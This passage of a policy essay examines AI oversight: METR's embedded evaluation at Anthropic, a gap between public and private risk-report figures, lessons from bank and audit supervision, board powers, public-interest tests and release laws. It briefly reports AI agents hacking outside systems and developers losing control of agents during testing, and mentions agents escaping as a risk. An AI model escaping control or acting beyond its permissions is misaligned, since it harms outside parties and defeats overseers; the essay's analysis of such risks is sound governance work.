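Anthropic has promised more than the Accord requires. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's September plan are supposed to examine training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. An evaluator who works alongside the staff can notice that a team has dropped a test or ignored an alarm, which nobody could learn by questioning the finished model.

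On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access like that of employees, and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

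Anthropic requires an evaluator to be independent, which rules out owning Anthropic shares or depending on the company financially. METR meets these conditions more easily than a commercial auditor would. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and an evaluator whose reputation comes from its access to frontier developers could lose some of that reputation if a developer stops granting it.

So far METR has been willing to disagree in public. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff worked from drafts and other material that Anthropic supplied, including an unredacted version of the report. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the models.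 METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions, and wrote that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Three months later METR had more access than before. That counts in Anthropic's favour, though a developer can tolerate criticism of a report more easily than an objection to a launch.

Deep access also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and that in May they had probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that worked at all six companies would hold secrets that each wanted to keep from the others. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's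 equipment, but the developer can then see what they examine.

### What METR could find out, and what it could publish

METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic is the best test so far of what such access achieves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about six months' work for one person. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

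METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR mainly measured this with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress on the index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

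An estimate this uncertain is hard to judge without the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. METR could freely state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

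Anthropic's reason for redacting is plausible, because the best evidence that AI is speeding up research is a detailed account of how it does so, which rivals would want to read. But Anthropic decides what to redact, and outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects a research method or spares the company embarrassment. A government office or another evaluator could read the full version and check whether each redaction was justified.

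The public has to take the estimate largely on trust. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can see which are competent and which are too friendly to developers. Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face breach came fairly close to this standard. The November assessment fell well short of it, presumably because describing a past accident reveals fewer commercial secrets than describing a research programme.

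Cotra also doubts that "verifying" describes what evaluators can do at present. Developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, so an evaluator has to produce new evidence, as a scientist would, and would miss most of what matters by only working through a checklist.

### The August risk report

METR's most useful finding was a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", the factor that would have met its threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version, which METR had also read, was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated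 a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

The public sentence was not false, but anyone who read it would have assumed a comfortable margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic's extra security and monitoring duties should have begun months earlier than they did.

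Nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the difference without a reader who had seen both versions, which is a strong argument for embedded evaluators. But the public report had gone uncorrected since August, and METR had no power to block a release or delay one while it finished its review. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published, and the release may well have been justified.

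### What banks and accountants have learned

As Karpf objected, bank supervision is much stronger than what Anthropic has set up. Government examiners work full time on the largest American banks and can demand almost any document, and their agencies can restrict a bank's business as well as fine it. In 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo to stop growing until it fixed its controls, after employees had opened accounts that customers never asked for. The bank kept serving its customers during the seven years the order lasted. The order is about as close a model as an AI regulator could find for imposing pacing on a single careless developer.

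Even so, examiners have often been too lenient. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. Beim found examiners who deferred to the banks and staff who were afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about conflicts of interest and then fired her. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

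Examiners can lose their independence without being bribed, because they need help every day from the people they examine, hear those people's reasons for everything, and may hope to work for them later. AI evaluators are probably more exposed to this than bank examiners, since they come from the same small field as the developers' researchers and could earn far more by working for a developer. Rotating the staff helps, although a newcomer takes months to understand the systems.

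Access and legal power do not guarantee quick action either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. They could have forced the bank to fix these problems sooner.

Financial auditors have a different problem, because the companies they check also pay them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also required audit firms to change the partner in charge every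 five years and set up a body to inspect the firms.

The Accord has no such rules. Accenture, for instance, has recently become an evaluator, and since 2025 it has also had a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. Accenture is large enough that this income probably doesn't determine its conclusions, but an auditor of Anthropic's accounts would struggle to get permission for a similar arrangement.

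An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that the way auditors are hired can make a large difference. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors found 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most.

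The six companies could copy this by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the evaluators. It would work less smoothly than in Gujarat, because very few groups can evaluate a frontier model and repeating an evaluation is much harder than measuring smoke a second time.

| Checker | What it can see | Who chooses and pays it | May it publish? | Can it halt training or release? |
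|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team under the Accord | Whatever the company allows | The company | Only with permission | Only if managers agree |
| External auditor under the Accord | Not specified | The company | Not specified | No |
| Board committee under the Accord | Reports from staff and auditors | The company | Not specified | Not specified, though the full board can |
| METR at Anthropic | Staff, internal data and private reports | Anthropic chooses it but does not pay it | Yes, after redactions | No |
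| Employee who blows the whistle | Whatever the job involves | The company | At some legal risk | No |
| Financial auditor | Accounts and records | Independent directors choose, the company pays | Yes, a formal opinion | No, but it can refuse to approve the accounts |
| Bank supervisor | Almost everything | A government agency | Mostly not | It can restrict the bank's business |

METR can tell the public a good deal, but it has no power to stop a developer. Bank supervisors can stop a great deal of what banks do, though they must keep most of their findings confidential. Financial auditors have influence because the law requires public companies to file audited accounts. No AI developer needs an evaluator's signature to release a model, and only a law could impose that requirement on all of them.

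### Directors and whistleblowers

Until then, a company's directors are the only people in the table who can stop an AI developer. Since 2024, OpenAI has had a safety committee with authority to delay releases, which is more than the Accord explicitly requires. The committee did not prevent the breach at Hugging Face, which came from an internal test, not a release. A board committee therefore needs authority over training and internal use, and it has to hear about problems in time to act. A committee that aims to hold its first meeting at the end of January can't do much about a model that launches in December.

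Directors can also lose their seats for using their power. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board that halted a release would face the same pressure from staff and investors with money at stake, although the OpenAI dispute was not about a particular release. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors who obstruct him. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company, is better protected, but Anthropic needs its approval only in narrow circumstances.

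Directors can act only on the information they receive. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the Accord, the teams that run the controls report to the board committee as well as to managers. If OpenAI's committee had received those warnings directly, it could at least have asked why the tests were continuing. This direct reporting is probably the most useful part of the Accord, provided directors see the reports before executives edit them.

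An employee whom both managers and directors ignore can go outside the company, at some personal risk. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal activity, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, goes further by protecting employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

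The protection may not cover an engineer who comes across a problem by accident, and it doesn't cover an embedded evaluator, who is not the developer's employee. A report also stops a release only if it reaches someone with the power to block the release. An employee who learns of a skipped test a week before launch can warn the state's attorney general, but the investigation would probably start after the model was in use.

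Developers could close part of this gap without waiting for a law. A company could let its embedded evaluators and safety staff take an objection directly to the board committee, and pause the training run or release for up to 14 days while the directors answered in writing. A mistaken objection would delay the work by at most two weeks. The directors could still overrule a correct objection, but their reasons would be on record, and the evaluators could publish that they had objected.

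## What it means for deployment to serve the public interest

A developer could satisfy a strict evaluator on every point and still release something that leaves many people worse off. Suppose an insurer licenses a model that reads claims and looks for lawful reasons to refuse them. The model never leaks data, never leaves its sandbox and does exactly what the insurer wants. It refuses claims over missing forms that clerks used to overlook when a family clearly deserved the money. Thousands of families lose their payments, but the developer's safety case still holds because nothing has malfunctioned.

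Weidinger asked for assurance that AI serves the public interest, a phrase people use to mean at least four things: that a release does the most good in total, that its gains and losses are shared fairly, that the public has agreed to it, or that it gives nobody too much power. A company's promise to serve the public interest commits it to very little unless it says which of these it means.

### Four meanings

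If the public interest is the greatest total benefit, a release serves it when total gains minus total losses are greater than under any alternative, including waiting. An agency could measure this in money or in years of healthy life over, say, five years. It could require the developer to publish an estimate before release, have someone else repeat the calculation a year later, and withdraw permission if the result had turned negative. But a total doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. A release that gave 100 million people $20 each and cost 10,000 people $100,000 each would have a net gain of $1 billion.

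People who care about fair distribution want to know who those 10,000 are. On one workable definition, a release is fair if no identifiable group ends up much worse off so that others can gain. A regulator could check whether nine in ten of the people who lose work to a system are earning at least 90% of their old pay two years later, counting any compensation. The developer could post a bond before release, which would go to the workers if too few reached that level. But a strict rule of this kind might block useful inventions, because nearly all of them have hurt somebody. It might have stopped electric light from replacing gas lamps, for example, because the change put lamplighters out of work.

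A release can be generous and fair even if nobody agreed to it. Consent requires that the people a system will affect, or representatives they can vote out, had a real chance to refuse it. This is fairly easy to check. A body with the legal power to refuse must have heard from opponents as well as the developer, published its reasons and voted in favour. A court could cancel a permit if the body had skipped one of those steps. But majorities make mistakes and can sacrifice a minority, and people in other countries would be affected without having a vote.

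A company's power becomes a problem when others cannot do without its system, switch to a substitute or overrule its decisions. A regulator might require that the nearest rival be no more than six months behind and that customers be able to move their work to it within 30 days. If a company failed that test, the competition authorities could make it license its system or sell part of its business. A ministry with exclusive access to a powerful model should face a similar test. The main objection is that, in most racing models, spreading a dangerous capability among more companies makes a race worse.

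### One release, four verdicts

Suppose a company wants to release a model that speeds up drug discovery and can do most clerical work. Patients would gain $60 billion a year from earlier medicines. Employers would replace a million clerical workers who earned $50,000 each, saving $50 billion a year, and pay the company $20 billion of that for the model. The workers would find other jobs at an average of $20,000, losing a total of $30 billion a year. Society would gain $80 billion a year, not counting the cost of running the model. The release would also put the company 18 months ahead of its nearest rival, and nobody has asked the public whether it should go ahead.

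| Meaning | Verdict on the release | What would change it | Verdict if a rival is a month behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | Passes | A large hidden cost | Passes, with much less at stake |
| Fair distribution | Fails | $30 billion a year for the workers | Fails until both companies' customers or owners pay |
| Consent | Fails | Approval by a body that could refuse | Fails |
| No undue concentration of power | Fails | Licensing the model to rivals | Probably passes |

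The remedies can also work against each other. If the company licensed its model to three rivals, it would lose its hold on the market, but competition would lower the price, leading employers to replace more clerks. Holding six months of hearings before a vote would reduce the total benefit by $40 billion.

Compensation fits best with the other aims. The employers and the company gain $50 billion between them, so they could pay the workers $30 billion and still be $20 billion better off. Economists often approve of a change if the winners could compensate the losers, a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. The release passes that test even if nobody pays, so a clerk who has lost $30,000 a year might receive nothing.

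If a rival will release a similar system next month whatever this company does, refusing permission would delay most of the effects by only a month. The benefit at stake then falls from $80 billion a year to a single gain of about $6.7 billion. The total benefit is still positive, but a fairly small danger specific to this model, such as its agents escaping, could now make it negative.

The clerks should have the same claim to compensation even if a rival was about to displace them anyway. Refusing to deploy would save each clerk only about $2,500, which is a weak reason to refuse, but the rival's plans do not reduce the company's share in displacing them. If the company could avoid paying by arguing that its rival would have taken the clerks' jobs, the rival could argue the same, and the clerks would get nothing. Companies could escape responsibility in a similar way if they all justified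 deployment by its marginal risk.

A rival's launch date does not show what the public wants. But if a rival is going to launch a similar system anyway, a vote on one company's product is rather pointless, so a legislature would do better to make a single decision covering all systems of that kind.

Only the conclusion about power should reverse, because a one-month lead is well under the six-month limit. But the prediction that a rival is about to launch will often come from the company that benefits from it. A regulator could grant permission on the condition that the company license its model if no rival has appeared within six months.

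The rival's release is also fixed only from the company's point of view. A government with authority over both companies can stop both releases, so it should weigh the full $80 billion and the full million jobs.

### How American agencies made vague standards usable

American legislators have often written standards about as vague as "the public interest" and left an agency to work out what they mean.

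Since 1934, the Federal Communications Commission has licensed broadcasters based on whether doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Commissioners appointed by the president decide each case from the station's application and any objections, and hold a hearing if important facts are in dispute. The losing side can appeal to a federal court in Washington. Congress never defined the phrase, and the economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that it had no definite meaning.

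That made it easy to grant favours. In 1958, FCC Commissioner Richard Mack resigned after congressional investigators found that he had taken money from a lawyer who was helping an applicant for a Miami television licence. In the 1960s the FCC restricted cable television, largely to protect existing stations. It also refused to let viewers formally challenge the licence of WLBT, a station in Jackson, Mississippi, with a record of keeping supporters of civil rights off the air. The appeals court ruled in 1966 that viewers had a right to take part. The FCC renewed the licence anyway, and in 1969 the court threw out the renewal.

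The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) answers a narrower question, which is whether a drug is safe and effective. In 1938, after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required evidence that medicines were safe, and in 1962 it required evidence that they were effective. Evidence of effectiveness must come from well-controlled studies, so "effective" usually means that patients who took the drug did better than a comparison group. FDA staff review the data, often ask outside experts to vote in public, and publish much of their reasoning when they approve a drug. If the FDA refuses approval, the company can request a hearing and then go to court. Patients have less recourse, and in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that terminally ill people have no constitutional right to drugs the FDA has not approved.

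Regulators can relax even a standard this concrete. In 2020, ten of eleven outside advisers voted against treating the one favourable trial of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug the next year because it cleared plaques from the brain and might therefore help patients. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen, which abandoned the drug in 2024. Fees from drug companies now pay for more than half of the FDA's drug reviews, which makes the reviews faster but also makes the agency depend on the companies it judges.

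For nuclear reactors, the standard is "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a reactor meets it after its staff and an independent committee of experts have reviewed the application. Neighbours can request a hearing before a licensing board, then appeal to the commission and the federal courts. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate, but may consider it when deciding whether to require more.

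Until 1975, a single US agency both promoted and licensed nuclear power. Congress split it up, which reduced the conflict of interest but did not end it. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio so that its owner could inspect it for cracks, but then let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers later found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only about a centimetre of lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money.

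The FDA's standard has probably worked best of the three, because experiments can show whether a drug meets it, but it also covers the least. The FDA does not consider whether patients can afford a drug or whether its maker dominates the market, whereas the FCC could consider almost anything and had the most room to favour its friends. An AI regulator with one broad public-interest test would have the same problem as the FCC. Separate tests for displaced workers, consent and market power would leave less room for favouritism. The regulator could also follow the NRC by first setting a minimum standard without regard to cost, then weighing costs against benefits only for requirements above that minimum. Outsiders would need a right of appeal like the one WLBT's viewers won, since a company can always afford to argue its own case.

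### Public benefit corporations

Some AI developers have put a kind of public-interest standard into their charters. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit specified in its charter.

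The duty to "balance" interests leaves directors almost complete freedom. Whether a board released or withheld the drug-discovery model, it could say that it had weighed the losses to both clerks and patients. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so the clerks cannot. The shareholders need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The law requires a report on the public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders. A majority of shareholders can also vote to drop the benefit-corporation status. Musk's xAI, formerly a Nevada benefit corporation, gave up that status in 2024.

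The form mostly protects directors who already want to put the public first, by making it harder for shareholders to sue them for giving up profit. It does little to make other directors do the same.

### The conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI accepted stricter duties because it needed two attorneys general not to object. It began as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2024 it planned to end the non-profit's control of its business. Delaware's attorney general had a say because she represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025, she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let OpenAI turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls.

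The California Attorney General's Office (2025) set out its terms in a memorandum that OpenAI signed:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. It also has an effective right of approval over safety practices during development.
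- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings.
- The company must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.
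- A San Francisco court settles disputes.

A court could apply most of these terms, unlike "balance". But the strongest ones cover only safety and security. If OpenAI built the drug-discovery model, the committee could stop it from giving out dangerous biological knowledge, but nobody would have a specific duty to consider the clerks. The directors could go on balancing interests when they made decisions affecting jobs, prices and market power. Some of the bargain was also local. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a promise to stay in California among the concessions, which benefits the state but does little for people elsewhere.

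The Foundation's control may not last either, because it depends on a special class of shares that the Foundation's board may give up. Critics doubt that the control is real even now. One of them, Weissman, called it "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* a year later, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general had required only two, so the weakness is in the requirement itself. The page also accuses the Foundation of neglecting a duty to give its safety committee enough staff, but the memorandum contains no such duty.

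The committee's remit included safety during development, but the Hugging Face breach came within nine months. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena by early November 2026. California sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits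 from the alleged practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

The quarterly meetings evidently did not give Bonta the information he wanted. He sued under California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances, which he could use even against a developer that had never signed a memorandum. The special conditions may have done some good that the public didn't see, for example if the committee delayed a model, but so far ordinary law has produced more visible pressure.

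### A promise to share the profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. In the paper's example, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything higher. A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them.

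Companies should find the clause easy to sign, because almost none of them will ever owe anything under it. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have paid nothing. World output is now above $100 trillion, so the first threshold is above $100 billion a year. The company with the drug-discovery model takes in $20 billion from it. Unless the company earned far more elsewhere, the clerks would get nothing, and the clause would not apply to the $30 billion that went to their employers.

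A larger pledge could also make a race safer, and Bova and colleagues asked whether companies would want to join one. In their main example, two companies with an enmity of 0.5 draw their capabilities at random from 0 to 2, and the chance of disaster is about 23%. If both pledge the entire windfall, the chance of disaster falls to zero, and each company can expect to be better off if it values a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. With five companies, the race is more dangerous and the threshold falls to 33 cents.

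Companies that already know who is ahead may still want to join. In the earlier race between teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, where both valued a donated dollar at 80 cents, a pledge of about 65% would raise the winner's safety level from 0.4 to 1. The stronger team's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 0.87, even after the donation. But a 10% pledge, the rate for a company with 2% of world output under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets, would raise safety only to about 0.44. The pledge that companies might plausibly sign is therefore much weaker than the one that works in the model. The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has joined, so a single holdout could block it.

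The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* makes the more basic objection that the clause operates only after one company has become extraordinarily rich. The people who depended on its donations would have little means of making it pay. The essay greatly understates the donation. It says that a company with profits of 10% of world output would give away 1.81% of those profits, but 1.81% is the donation's share of world output. The company would actually give away about 18% of its profits. The objection still holds, because the company would keep more than four-fifths of them.

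The Collective Intelligence Project would rather spread the benefits earlier, for instance by sharing computing power across countries or helping more people own part of AI companies. Its suggestion that developers make new models work in more languages and easy for ordinary people to use would be a practical condition for release. A regulator could take a week to check whether a model met that condition, but the condition would not help the clerks.

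O'Keefe and colleagues also wanted everyone to have some voice in deciding where the money goes. They suggested electing some of the people in charge or letting individuals challenge them in court. A fair distribution would then depend partly on consent.

### Asking the public

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that now has more than 71,000 signatories. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Developers would therefore need public consent before they build the system, and even proof of safety would not be enough to lift the ban.

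The statement leaves open who counts as a scientist, how many scientists must agree, and how to measure public buy-in. A government could fill these gaps by requiring, for example, agreement from three-quarters of a panel of scientists with no financial ties to developers, followed by a law and a referendum. Scientists disagree about most questions at the edge of their field, so a strict requirement for scientific agreement could amount to a permanent ban. Some signatories might be content with that. The ban would also leave much transformative AI uncovered, because a model could do most clerical work without being superintelligent.

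Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement's demand and 5% support for the status quo. Even in a poll by campaigners, wording alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. On this evidence, the public has not consented to the race. But the same poll would be a poor way to give consent, because people can answer it in ten seconds without having heard the case that AI could speed up medical progress.

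Citizens' assemblies try to fix this by choosing ordinary people at random and giving them time, evidence and speakers from both sides. Ireland held one on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Its 99 members recommended changing the constitution, and in 2018 the country did so by referendum, with 66% in favour. The assembly's advice had an effect because legislators and voters acted on it.

Public exercises on AI have had smaller effects. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and was about as capable. The lasting change was a principle about respect for disability rights, which Anthropic added to the rules for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in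 2025 about how its models should behave and adopted some of the changes their answers suggested. In Belgium, 60 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends on AI policy in 2024 and produced a purely advisory report.

Taiwan's public deliberation came closest to changing the law. In March 2024, the digital ministry gathered about 450 people online to discuss false information and AI, including fraudulent advertisements. That July, the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers' identities. Politicians were already under pressure over scams, so the deliberation may have shaped or hastened the law rather than caused it.

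In all of these exercises, the companies asked the public how a chatbot should behave but decided for themselves whether to release it. The public's answers may have improved the products, but the public did not consent to their release, because it could only suggest changes.

Assemblies are also slow. Ireland's assembly spent five weekends on abortion over about five months, and frontier developers often release several models in that time. A government could instead ask an assembly about a class of systems before they exist. For example, it could ask whether companies may release models that do most clerical work, and what those companies would owe the people who lose their jobs. The members would have to rely on forecasts, but clerical workers could take part while they still had bargaining power.

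## Laws that make release conditional

An assembly's answer doesn't bind companies until a legislature turns it into law. Legislators can make a developer publish its safety plans, let officials examine a model before release or block its release, or forbid any release without a licence. Later, a court can order a developer to stop, and victims can sue for damages. The earlier tools can prevent more harm, but officials using them know less about what the model will do.

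### What each tool does to a race

Of these laws, a duty to disclose changes the race least, because a developer that publishes its test results still gains just as much from reaching transformative AI first. Disclosure mostly gives other people information they can act on. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, for instance, rivals can hold back only if they see how fast the others are moving.

A law requiring pre-release access gives officials a fixed period to examine a model. If the period is 45 days, a company that finishes its model on 1 March may release it on 15 April, and a competitor that finishes on 1 April may release on 16 May. The first company is still a month ahead, so the law doesn't reduce its incentive to finish first. The law does prevent either company from shortening the examination to overtake the other.

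A power to block release can give racing developers a reason to do safety work, but only if officials' tests catch enough careless models. Suppose proper safety work takes a month, and a developer that skips it has a 40% chance of a refusal that sets it back three months. Skipping the work then causes an average delay of 1.2 months, so the careful developer is faster. If officials would catch only one careless model in five, the average delay falls to 0.6 months, and a racing developer would skip the work.

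Licensing keeps a model off the market until a regulator approves it. If the regulator can review ten models a quarter and receives fifteen, the other five wait, whereas under a power to block they would go on sale. Developers who need licences therefore want a well-staffed regulator, while those who face only a power to block may prefer an overworked one. But licensing also delays safe models, and officials who control the queue can do favours, as the FCC did with television licences.

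An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can issue one without a new AI law, but needs evidence of a specific wrong, and that evidence often appears only after the damage is done. A developer that expects the case to take a year may release its system anyway because it thinks a year's lead over competitors is worth being sued.

Liability acts last, and even when a company can pay for the damage, liability does not reduce the reward for releasing first. It only makes the developer account for the harm it causes. Suppose an early release earns a developer $1 billion, all of it taken from rivals, and carries a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage. The expected liability is $500 million, so the developer goes ahead. Society loses, because the expected damage exceeds the small benefit to customers of buying the same product from a different company a few weeks sooner.

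An order to stop a model after release works only if someone can carry it out. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a July bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This is feasible for models that run on the developer's own computers but much harder for open-weight models.

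### What Washington already does

The US government has been using some of these tools without a statute written for them. At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. The order called for access to models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

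An October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that all this amounts to licensing in practice. The order states that nobody has to apply for anything, but a request is hard to refuse when a rival has just lost its best products for 19 days. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) takes a similar view, describing a proposed licensing law as in effect formalising what the administration already does.

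Export controls are an awkward way to make release conditional. They let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies certain technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. A company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign may have to withdraw a model from everyone. The statute also exempts these decisions from most ordinary rules on public consultation and court review, so developers have few ways to contest them.

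The larger defect is that the government has shown it can enforce a condition on release but has not told the public what the condition is. In early November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not release information about its framework. A developer planning a release would want to know which capabilities trigger a review, which test results count as failing, how long officials may take, whether they must give reasons and where to appeal.

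Secrecy also wastes the main advantage of a power to block releases, which is that it can give developers a reason to do safety work. That work speeds up a release only if the developer knows what would satisfy the officials. Otherwise, the developer may do better to spend the money on lobbying. Officials may have good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a published one, but that doesn't justify hiding the deadline or the route of appeal.

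### What is in force in Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act comes closest to a published condition on frontier models. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not these duties.

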